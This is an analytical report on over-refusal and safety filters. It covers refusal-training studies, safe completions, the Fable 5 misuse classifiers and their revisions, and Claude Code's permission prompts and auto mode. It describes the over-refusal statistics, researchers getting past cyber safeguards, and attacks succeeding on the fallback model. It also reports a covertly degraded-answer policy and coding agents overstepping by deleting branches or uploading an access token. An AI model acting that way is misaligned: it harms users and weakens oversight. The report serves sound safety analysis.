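Loosening either model makes it refuse fewer harmless requests but answer more harmful ones. Across all four versions, however, the correlation between the two error rates is only −0.15, because the stronger model makes fewer errors of both kinds. The more models differ in their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the less their refusal rates indicate how safe they are.

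This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Cui and colleagues also compared different models. Their choice of requests probably matters, because they calculated the correlation on the 1,000 hard requests, while the audit, judging by its margins of error, used all 80,000. Many models struggle to distinguish the hard requests from harmful ones, so differences in threshold would be the main influence on the correlation.

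The two studies also defined a miss differently. Cui and colleagues counted any harmful request that a model did not refuse, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted only unsafe answers. If a model responds to a hateful question by correcting its premise, that is a miss under the first definition but not the second. A model can therefore be safe under the second definition without refusing much, which weakens the link between safety and refusal.

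### Training models to tell requests apart

Lu and colleagues published a method called contrastive refinement in March 2026. It adds a step before safety training, using 500 harmful requests and XSTest's 250 safe questions. This step adjusts the model's activations, the numbers it computes partway through processing a request. The activations become more alike for two harmful requests or two harmless ones, and less alike for a harmful request and a harmless one. The adjustment is strongest for the mixed pairs that the model separates least well. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this lowers an upper limit on *K*, so later refusal training should affect harmless requests less.

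| Model | Harmless OR-Bench requests answered: standard training | With refinement | Safe responses to harmful requests: standard training | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

The middle model answered twice as many harmless requests, while its safety score fell by one percentage point. A higher threshold alone would probably not achieve this. The researchers also tried adding the XSTest questions, with proper answers, to the ordinary training examples. That raised the middle model's rate of answering harmless requests to only 53% and did not improve Llama 3's. The models did even better on XSTest, but they had trained on its questions, so the OR-Bench results are more informative.

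As a side effect, refinement lowered Llama 3's score on a set of difficult science questions from 56% to 51%, and an AI judge preferred the refined model's answers to the standard version's only 46% of the time. None of the three models is large, and Lu and colleagues say that bigger ones still need testing.

Kim and Kim's method, from September 2026, changes only the training examples. They split each refusal into a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons that follow, then trained models on the reasons alone. The share of XSTest's safe questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose from 39% to 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set but rose from 2% to 6% on another.

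A higher threshold may therefore explain part of the gain, but not all of it. Even on the less favourable set of harmful requests, the distance between the bell curves grows from about 1.8 to 2.1. Safety also stayed about the same on four sets of requests worded to get around a model's training.

Over-refusal seems to come partly from repetition rather than from the wording of the refusal. When Kim and Kim replaced the stock sentence with "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44% of the safe questions. Using 15 differently worded refusals raised the figure to 55%. The model apparently learns to associate a fixed opening with alarming words easily, whereas a reason depends more on what the request says. The model answered 80% of safe questions when the reasons named the requested action, compared with 66% when they were general.

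### Judging the answer instead of the request

Neither of these methods can tell a shopkeeper from a shoplifter who types the same question. OpenAI's safe completions, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, try to make that distinction matter less. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the training works. Instead of rewarding the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse, it scores the response for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), each from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

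reward = *h* × *s*.

A complete but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and so receive no reward. A curt refusal is safe but barely helpful, so it might receive 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details could receive 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety rules allow. If it can't safely answer any of the question, it can still get some reward by explaining why and suggesting an alternative.

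Yuan and colleagues show why judging the request can fail in both directions. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, for the same technical details about igniting a firework material twice, with slightly different wording. It answered one version in full and refused the other. GPT-5 withheld the details and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers.

To isolate the effect of the training, the researchers made two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. Outside reviewers compared the two versions' responses to requests about illicit behaviour, without knowing which version had written each response.

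| Version | Responses rated safe | More helpful of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |

The reviewers rated the remaining pairs equally helpful. The comparison is good evidence of a better overall balance, although OpenAI ran the study on its own product. It is weaker evidence about over-refusal, because when an AI grader scored responses to harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests separately, helpfulness rose only slightly for the harmless ones. It rose most for the malicious ones, where explanations and alternatives replaced bare refusals.

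Safe completions may reduce the harm from each false positive as much as they reduce the number of false positives. A student who asks a harmless biology question and gets a general answer is better off than one who gets only a one-sentence apology, and has less reason to look for another assistant. Safe completions may also make misses less harmful. Among unsafe responses to biology requests, an AI grader rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may not account for the whole difference.

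*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse but is meant to make the refusal more useful.

### Who loosens the filter

Developers have the most control over trained refusals, and the evidence of loosening is strongest there. Meta's removal of the Llama 2 system prompt is the clearest case, because the researchers whose criticism helped bring it about also measured the result. The change in GPT-3.5 Turbo was much larger and let through many more harmful requests. Cui and colleagues describe it as a fix for over-refusal, but they don't document OpenAI's reasons, so it could also have been a side effect of other training.

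OpenAI also changed its rules when it adopted safe completions. Its models had previously refused any request that sought advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled one that did. The test is now whether the response would make harm materially easier, which allows, for example, a broad overview of how thieves steal cars. Yuan and colleagues say the old rules suited early models but prevented newer ones from responding with more nuance. The new training also made dangerous details less likely, so whether this counts as weakening depends on whether such overviews help anyone commit a crime.

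Businesses that build products on these models can write their own system prompts or pick a less restrictive model. The audit shows that they have a wide choice of models, and a business that handles harmless requests that sound alarming all day has an obvious reason to choose a less restrictive one. But Al Hasan and Biswas did not ask businesses what they had chosen or why. They warn that permissive models need stronger moderation by whoever deploys them, so requests would still be filtered, but by the business instead of the model.

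The Hacker News thread shows that Claude 2.1's refusals annoyed individual users, but not that any of them left. A user who wanted to leave a model could have done so without disabling anything. In late 2023, someone tired of Llama 2 could have switched to the original Mistral 7B, which its developer described as intentionally unmoderated and which fully answered 64% of XSTest's unsafe questions. Tests of Llama 2 would not have revealed that user's loss of protection, because Llama 2 would still have refused the same requests.

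## Claude Fable 5's misuse classifiers in 2026

A user who tires of one assistant's refusals can take the question to another model. With Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, that switch is usually automatic. When a classifier flags a request as possibly dangerous, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and has changed them several times since. It tightened the cybersecurity classifier in June, after the US government intervened, and narrowed the biology classifier in August to reduce false positives. The August change may have reduced protection only slightly, but Anthropic announced it without the figures needed to confirm this.

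### How the classifiers work

The classifiers are small AI models, separate from Fable 5, that check both users' requests and Fable 5's replies. Anthropic says that at launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Flagged requests in these areas went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

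Fable 5 has also learned to refuse some requests itself, but the classifiers are separate from the model, so Anthropic can offer the same model with fewer safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with some of the classifiers removed, and only vetted organisations can use it.

Like a safe completion, a fallback makes each false positive less disruptive because the user still gets an answer, but the switch can be a nuisance. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and that the same request may then trigger another fallback because it is still part of the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else Fable 5 reads, so a user can lose access to the model because of words someone else wrote. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API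 get no answer to a flagged request unless they have set up a fallback.

Fallbacks may also weaken security. The programmer and blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that in Anthropic's own attack tests of a later version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If the same is true in ordinary use, a needless fallback moves the conversation to a model with weaker defences.

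### The 2025 precedent

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, had already shown that a classifier could stop most attacks without blocking many harmless requests. In its method, developers write a "constitution", a set of rules for which content is allowed. They then use a language model to generate many harmless and harmful examples from the rules, and train the classifiers on those examples.

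An early prototype of the classifiers was hard to get around but refused too many harmless requests. Researchers then tested an improved version against 10,000 artificial attacks, and it cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The classifiers also made the model about 24% more expensive to run.

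Anthropic's safeguards plan for its stronger models included real-time classifiers for a narrow set of questions about weapons, alongside offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty programme that pays people for finding weaknesses. Fable 5's classifiers triggered in just under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38%, because it counts sessions, which can contain dozens of requests, and because Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects. The increase came mostly from what Anthropic chose to block, so it doesn't show that the technology had got worse.

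### Why biology and cybersecurity are hard to judge

In biology and cybersecurity, a harmless request and a dangerous one can be identical, so a better classifier can't always separate them by content alone, as a better camera can distinguish a plastic bag from a child.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In a third example, from the launch announcement, Mythos 5 was good at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy, a skill that could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

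In cybersecurity, a defender who wants to repair a flaw in a program and an attacker who wants to exploit it must both find it first. A request to look for flaws is therefore weak evidence of what the person will do with the answer. Anthropic points out that people with bad intentions also have good reason to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

More training can't fully overcome this, because the classifier, like the chat assistant asked about shoplifting, doesn't know who is asking.

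### Why Anthropic chose a wide safety margin

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the classifiers are supposed to block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones that could serve attack or defence. The classifiers also block a safety margin of requests beyond these. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology the classifiers blocked almost everything.

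Anthropic gave two main reasons. It thought Fable 5 could give malicious users help they couldn't get elsewhere, with potentially catastrophic results. It also wanted to release the model quickly. A more precise biology classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and until then only the vetted group could have used the model. Anthropic said in advance that the false positives would frustrate people and promised to reduce them.

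This is the threshold rule from the start of the report, with a very large *h*. Suppose, using an invented base rate, that one session in 10,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and that the classifiers flag 5% of sessions, including every dangerous one. Then one in every 500 sessions with a fallback is dangerous, so precision is 0.2%. The classifiers are still worth having if a miss does more than about 500 times as much harm as a needless fallback. That condition is easily met if the miss might contribute to a biological attack and the fallback only means a slightly worse answer.

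A wide margin also gives some protection against people who get around the classifiers. Many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow range of behaviour, and if that range lies inside the margin, the attacker gets nothing very dangerous.

### Who met the blocks

The 5% figure is an average, and the blocks were very unevenly spread. If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, the overall rate could still be under 5% even though biologists could hardly use the model.

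*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects independent testers' results from Fable 5's first few days. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The model also refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks.

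Vals AI's results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, show how much a fallback model can reduce the effect of false positives. The score was 93% when Opus answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals AI counted every block as a failure. The classifiers must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions, even though these exam questions are almost certainly harmless. A user with fallback switched on would barely have noticed, because Opus could answer most of the blocked questions, but a developer without it would have thought the model was broken.

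Switching to Opus lowers performance more on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate for tasks diverted to Opus was 17.6%. The diverted tasks were a different set, so some of that gap could reflect differences in difficulty.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the classifiers blocked a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

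### The limits that users couldn't see

The loudest complaints in the first two days were about a separate restriction, on requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. These requests triggered no fallback and no notice. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic had deliberately made the answers less useful. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

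Researchers found the policy in the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". By 10 June, Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the restriction visible. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on 11 June.

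Most of the critics Goldman quotes objected to the secrecy, or to Anthropic limiting other people's AI research while continuing its own, so false positives alone don't explain this reversal. But hidden blocks make false positives harder to deal with. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak at the task or the filter has made a mistake, so they can't report the mistake and may act on the answer. The company would therefore hear fewer complaints, even though each error would do more damage.

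### The tighter classifier of 30 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models. It couldn't check nationality reliably, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model had identified some software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tried could produce the demonstration. The company concluded that the researchers had got into the safety margin but had not reached anything uniquely dangerous.

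Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By Anthropic's own account, programmers began to get more false positives so that its classifiers could block something that was mostly routine defensive work. The company had good reason to accept this, because a suspension of a few weeks had shown that one publicised miss, even a minor one, could hurt it far more than annoying a large number of programmers. Anthropic has an interest in calling the miss minor, although it says government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

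Programmers soon complained on Reddit and elsewhere that Fable 5 kept falling back to Opus 4.8, according to *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, an article on the German site it-daily. In one reported case, it did so when asked to look for unused lines of code. Words such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" seemed to set off the classifier. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, so Rust programmers can hardly avoid it. Llama 2 had made similar errors with harmless phrases about killing time and cans of coke.

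These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post, so they can't show how common the problem was. Some users thought Anthropic had made the model itself worse. According to paddo, an outside testing company showed within a day that the model was unchanged and that the classifier was passing its hardest tasks to Opus.

### Whether the August update weakened the filter

Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier on 7 August. In the company's tests, it reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and health professionals could get more help with clinical questions. Requests involving virology, toxicology, molecular design and other dual-use work, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications, still triggered a fallback, now to the newer Claude Opus 5.

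Anthropic's statement makes clear that false positives were the reason for this change. Complaints may have sped it up, but the company had promised to narrow the classifier before anyone outside had complained. It is harder to establish whether the change also let more hazards through.

Anthropic says that it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. These are ways to try to make a classifier better at telling harmful content from harmless content. But the diagram in the announcement also shows the blocking boundary moving towards the dangerous end, which on its own would amount to raising the threshold. The company checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no miss rate for either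 version, so "generally" could mean 99.9% of the time or 90%.

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose the launch classifier blocked 90% of harmless biology requests and missed one dangerous request in 1,000. Cutting false positives by 85% would leave it blocking 13.5% of harmless requests. The table compares two ways of making that cut, using the same bell curves as before.

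| Invented biology classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| August, if only the threshold moved | 13.5% | 24% | 1.8 |
| August, if misses stayed the same | 13.5% | 0.1% | 4.2 |

Both August versions fit the one number Anthropic published. In the first, the filter has become nearly useless against a persistent attacker, who would need only a few attempts to get past it, while in the second nobody has lost any protection.

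The second is more plausible than the jump from 1.8 to 4.2 suggests. At launch, the classifier was designed to block nearly all biology, not to distinguish a lesson on vaccines from work on a weapon. Rules that made this distinction could have greatly improved discrimination in one step. Dual-use research, where Fable 5 could probably have helped an attacker most, also stayed blocked.

There is still reason to expect some extra misses. A filter that blocks a whole subject only has to recognise the subject, but one that allows part of it also has to classify each request within the subject, and it will sometimes be wrong. The August update probably mostly improved the classifiers' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the loss of protection could be anything from negligible to serious.

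Anthropic's announcements share a gap that makes such questions hard to settle:

| Announcement | Blocked requests | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, launch | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | An outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with no single-message harmful cyber requests; no rate for biology |
| 30 June, cybersecurity | More harmless coding requests flagged; no figure | Under 1% for the one reported technique |
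| 7 August, biology | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No figure |

In June, Anthropic reported how well the new classifier caught a hazard but not how many more harmless requests it blocked. In August, it did the reverse. A signal detection analysis requires both rates for the same filter, before and after the change. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep detailed results from attackers, but a rounded miss rate on a fixed set of test requests would reveal little about how to get past the classifier.

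Evidence of actual misuse is not very informative yet. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of people abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos. That is mildly reassuring, but Fable 5 had been available for only part of the summer, and the report can't include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

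### Cybersecurity rules in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and said that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The evidence that it loosened the rules is stronger for this release. Anthropic says in the new model's safety documentation that everyone may now use it to find vulnerabilities in source code. When Fable 5 launched, the company considered such requests ambiguous and blocked them.

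Finding vulnerabilities was also the main thing Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Within about two months, Anthropic had gone from training a classifier to block this work to allowing much of it for all users. If weaker models could already do the same work, as Anthropic's tests suggested, the change gave attackers little new ability. The earlier block may have mainly annoyed people fixing their own code.

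Anthropic had shortened the list of forbidden activities, but according to the same document, it chose a wider safety margin for the cyber requests it still blocks because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

That buffer measurably lowers performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so any difference in their scores beyond chance comes from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards blocking tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

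By September, Anthropic was also charging customers for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers blocked before Fable had written anything. At the launch price of $10 per million tokens (word fragments), a blocked request that included 100,000 tokens of documents would cost about a dollar. Anthropic says that this makes coordinated attacks on its safeguards harder, since an attacker who probes the classifier thousands of times now has to pay each time.

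Anthropic also charges honest users whose requests are blocked by mistake, which moves more of the cost of false positives from the company to its customers. It limited the charge to the areas where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. Those areas don't include cybersecurity, so requests blocked there before any output remain free.

### Pressure from customers and governments

Anthropic is the operator in this case, because only Anthropic can adjust the classifiers. Its customers can turn off automatic switching, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation. They can't turn off the filter, but they can stop using the service.

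Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the classifiers' interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). This is one businessman's report about his own customers, and his company benefits when people use several models, but it is more direct evidence than the studies of over-refusal provide.

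The people harmed by a miss would mostly be neither Anthropic nor its customers. A company that heard only from customers would therefore tend to set the threshold too high. The export controls changed that for a while by making a miss harmful to Anthropic too. But a government that reacts strongly to any miss can push a company to set the threshold too low, especially if it treats a breach of the safety margin like a breach of what the margin protects. Anthropic has proposed scoring such breaches by how much new capability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and find.

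A company facing these pressures can also delay a model's release until its classifiers improve. Anthropic rejected that option in June and released Fable 5 with very broad classifiers. A delay avoids both false positives and missed misuse, but it also keeps people from using the model for harmless purposes.

### Verified access for professionals

Verifying users is one solution if the problem is that the classifier can't identify who is asking. Anthropic offers vetted users the same models with fewer restrictions. Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software, gave members Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. A Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program followed for other professionals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) says the company had recently expanded both verification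 programmes and that organisations could apply for Mythos through them.

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fuller access to its models' cybersecurity abilities once they verify their identity.

The threshold rule shows why this can work. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless block, the filter should intervene when the chance of danger is above about 1 in 10,000. With the same classifier and threshold, it should block a request if one in 1,000 members of the public who send it is malicious, but allow the same request from verified researchers if only one in 100,000 of them is.

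Verification also produces errors. A student or independent researcher may have a good reason to ask but no employer to vouch for them. A malicious person may pass the checks or use somebody else's access. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The model had been accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out.

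### Eleven months without a biology filter

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a much larger gap, unrelated to verification programmes. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted them, but many of those companies couldn't have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

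According to the published accounts, the classifiers were off because the contractors' traffic mistakenly carried a setting meant only for internal use. Nothing in those accounts indicates that somebody switched the classifiers off because they kept interrupting the contractors' work. Anthropic may have created the setting so that its own staff could work without interruptions, but that is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why the setting reached the contractors.

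The setting also turned off the log of flagged requests, so reviewers received no record of them. Anthropic later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the contractors' conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Anthropic found no sign of worrying misuse in those 62. Sonnet 5 may have missed some dangerous conversations, but a serious weapons project would probably have needed many conversations, so Sonnet 5 would have had several chances to detect it.

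Anthropic has since raised its February estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that its main concern is other possible gaps like this one. Programmers complained within days when Fable 5's classifiers blocked too much, but a contractor whose questions all went through had no reason to report a gap, which makes such gaps hard to find.

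## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can switch off most of its safety checks, whereas users of Claude Fable 5 can't switch off its classifiers. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits the files in a software project and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from running a test to deleting a database. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for the user's approval before each step that might change something.

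By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default instead of prompts. The check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did in the company's own study, but it missed most of the actions it should have blocked in an independent test on ambiguous tasks.

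### Why the agent asks about nearly everything

The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. What "clean" deletes depends on a file of instructions in the project. It removes a folder that the next step recreates in one project, but the source code and the record of all earlier versions in another. A check that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

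Even if a program could predict exactly what a command would delete, it would still have to determine whether the user wanted that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which agents did more than users wanted while carrying out tasks. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from the shared copy of a project. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

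According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code required approval for every shell command and file edit by default. It asked so often because it couldn't predict which commands a user would object to. Few actions a user would object to can run without a prompt, but the prompts protect the project only if somebody reads them.

Programmers lose time and concentration to each prompt. Approving a bad command can destroy their own work, but it can also harm colleagues who share the same servers or customers whose records are in the database.

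### How users got rid of the prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. Anthropic attributes the high approval rates to approval fatigue, which is alert fatigue caused by permission prompts.

As with doctors' overrides of drug alerts, the approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic contrasts the prompts with the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work. Users approve only 61% of those plans, so they do read some of what the agent shows them. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they prefer a different design.

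Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, which are programs such as Python that run whatever code they receive. Nearly everyone with a rule had a broad one if those are percentages of all users, or about half did if they are percentages of the people with rules.

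A programmer who wants to stop prompts about running tests might write a rule that allows every Python command. That rule is almost as broad as one that allows everything, because a few lines of Python can delete files or send them to a stranger.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either turned the prompts off for a session or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines a drastic step with one that may cover only one kind of command. The clearest figure is that 25% of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips permission checks, though some of those may have run in isolated environments, the only place where Anthropic recommends using that mode.

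The only purpose of such a rule is to stop prompts, so users almost certainly wanted fewer of them, though they may not all have been tired of false positives. Someone who wants an agent to work overnight has to turn the prompts off even if most of them are justified, because the first one would halt the work until morning. Nearly all prompts concern harmless commands, which makes the two motives hard to separate. According to Anthropic, at least one company, Gusto, adopted the automated check because fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

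### A dangerous command shown to 1,053 people

To find out how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

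The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

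If the testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, they would have caught only six more dangerous commands, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. They blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. The programmer and blogger Willison points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

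Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, and hospital studies of drug alerts rarely measure it so directly. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who approved everything without reading may have got through more prompts, which would lower the later rate even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by choosing the position of the dangerous prompt at random in advance, but it doesn't say whether it did.

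Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even among those shown near the start. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", or they may have failed to recognise the danger.

The testers may also not have cared, because the code wasn't theirs and they lost nothing if a command wiped a test environment. A programmer working on a company's live database has much more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic ran the study on its own product, which it was preparing to make the default. The study reported no false-positive rate for auto mode on the testers' ordinary commands, so the 89% is hard to judge. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that auto mode probably beats inattentive reviewers, but the study doesn't show how it compares with careful ones.

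If real users were no more careful than the testers, prompts would have blocked less than 13.6% of dangerous commands in practice, because a quarter of sessions ran without them. The share blocked would be at most 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%, and the rules that exempt Python and other interpreters would lower it further.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

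This comparison is based on real work, but people chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if auto mode were no safer.

### A classifier that checks twice

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo the changes. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier. Auto mode ignores any permission rule that a user has written if it is broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as permission for all Python commands. Switching to auto mode therefore restored a check that users with such rules had removed.

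The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage considers the same information again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions from its employees' sessions and on invented attempts to leak data:

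| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of examples | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

Out of 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block 17, while the two stages together would block about one. But the second stage also leads to more misses, because it checks only the actions that the first has blocked. It can release a dangerous action, but it can't catch one that the first stage let through.

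Besides raising the threshold, it improves discrimination, from about 2.9 to 3.6 on the bell-curve measure from earlier. If Anthropic had cut false blocks to 0.4% by raising the first stage's threshold, the classifier would have missed about 40% of the overreaching actions instead of 17%.

The miss rates are much less certain than the false-block rates because they come from only 52 examples. A 17% miss rate is about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The examples also include only actions that an employee refused or that somebody noticed afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

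Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. It prevents about 81 false blocks per 1,000 harmless actions and adds about 104 misses per 1,000 dangerous ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the second stage does more good than harm only when fewer than about one action in 1,300 is dangerous. Anthropic does not report how often dangerous actions occur, but it had difficulty collecting even 52 examples, which suggests that they are rare.

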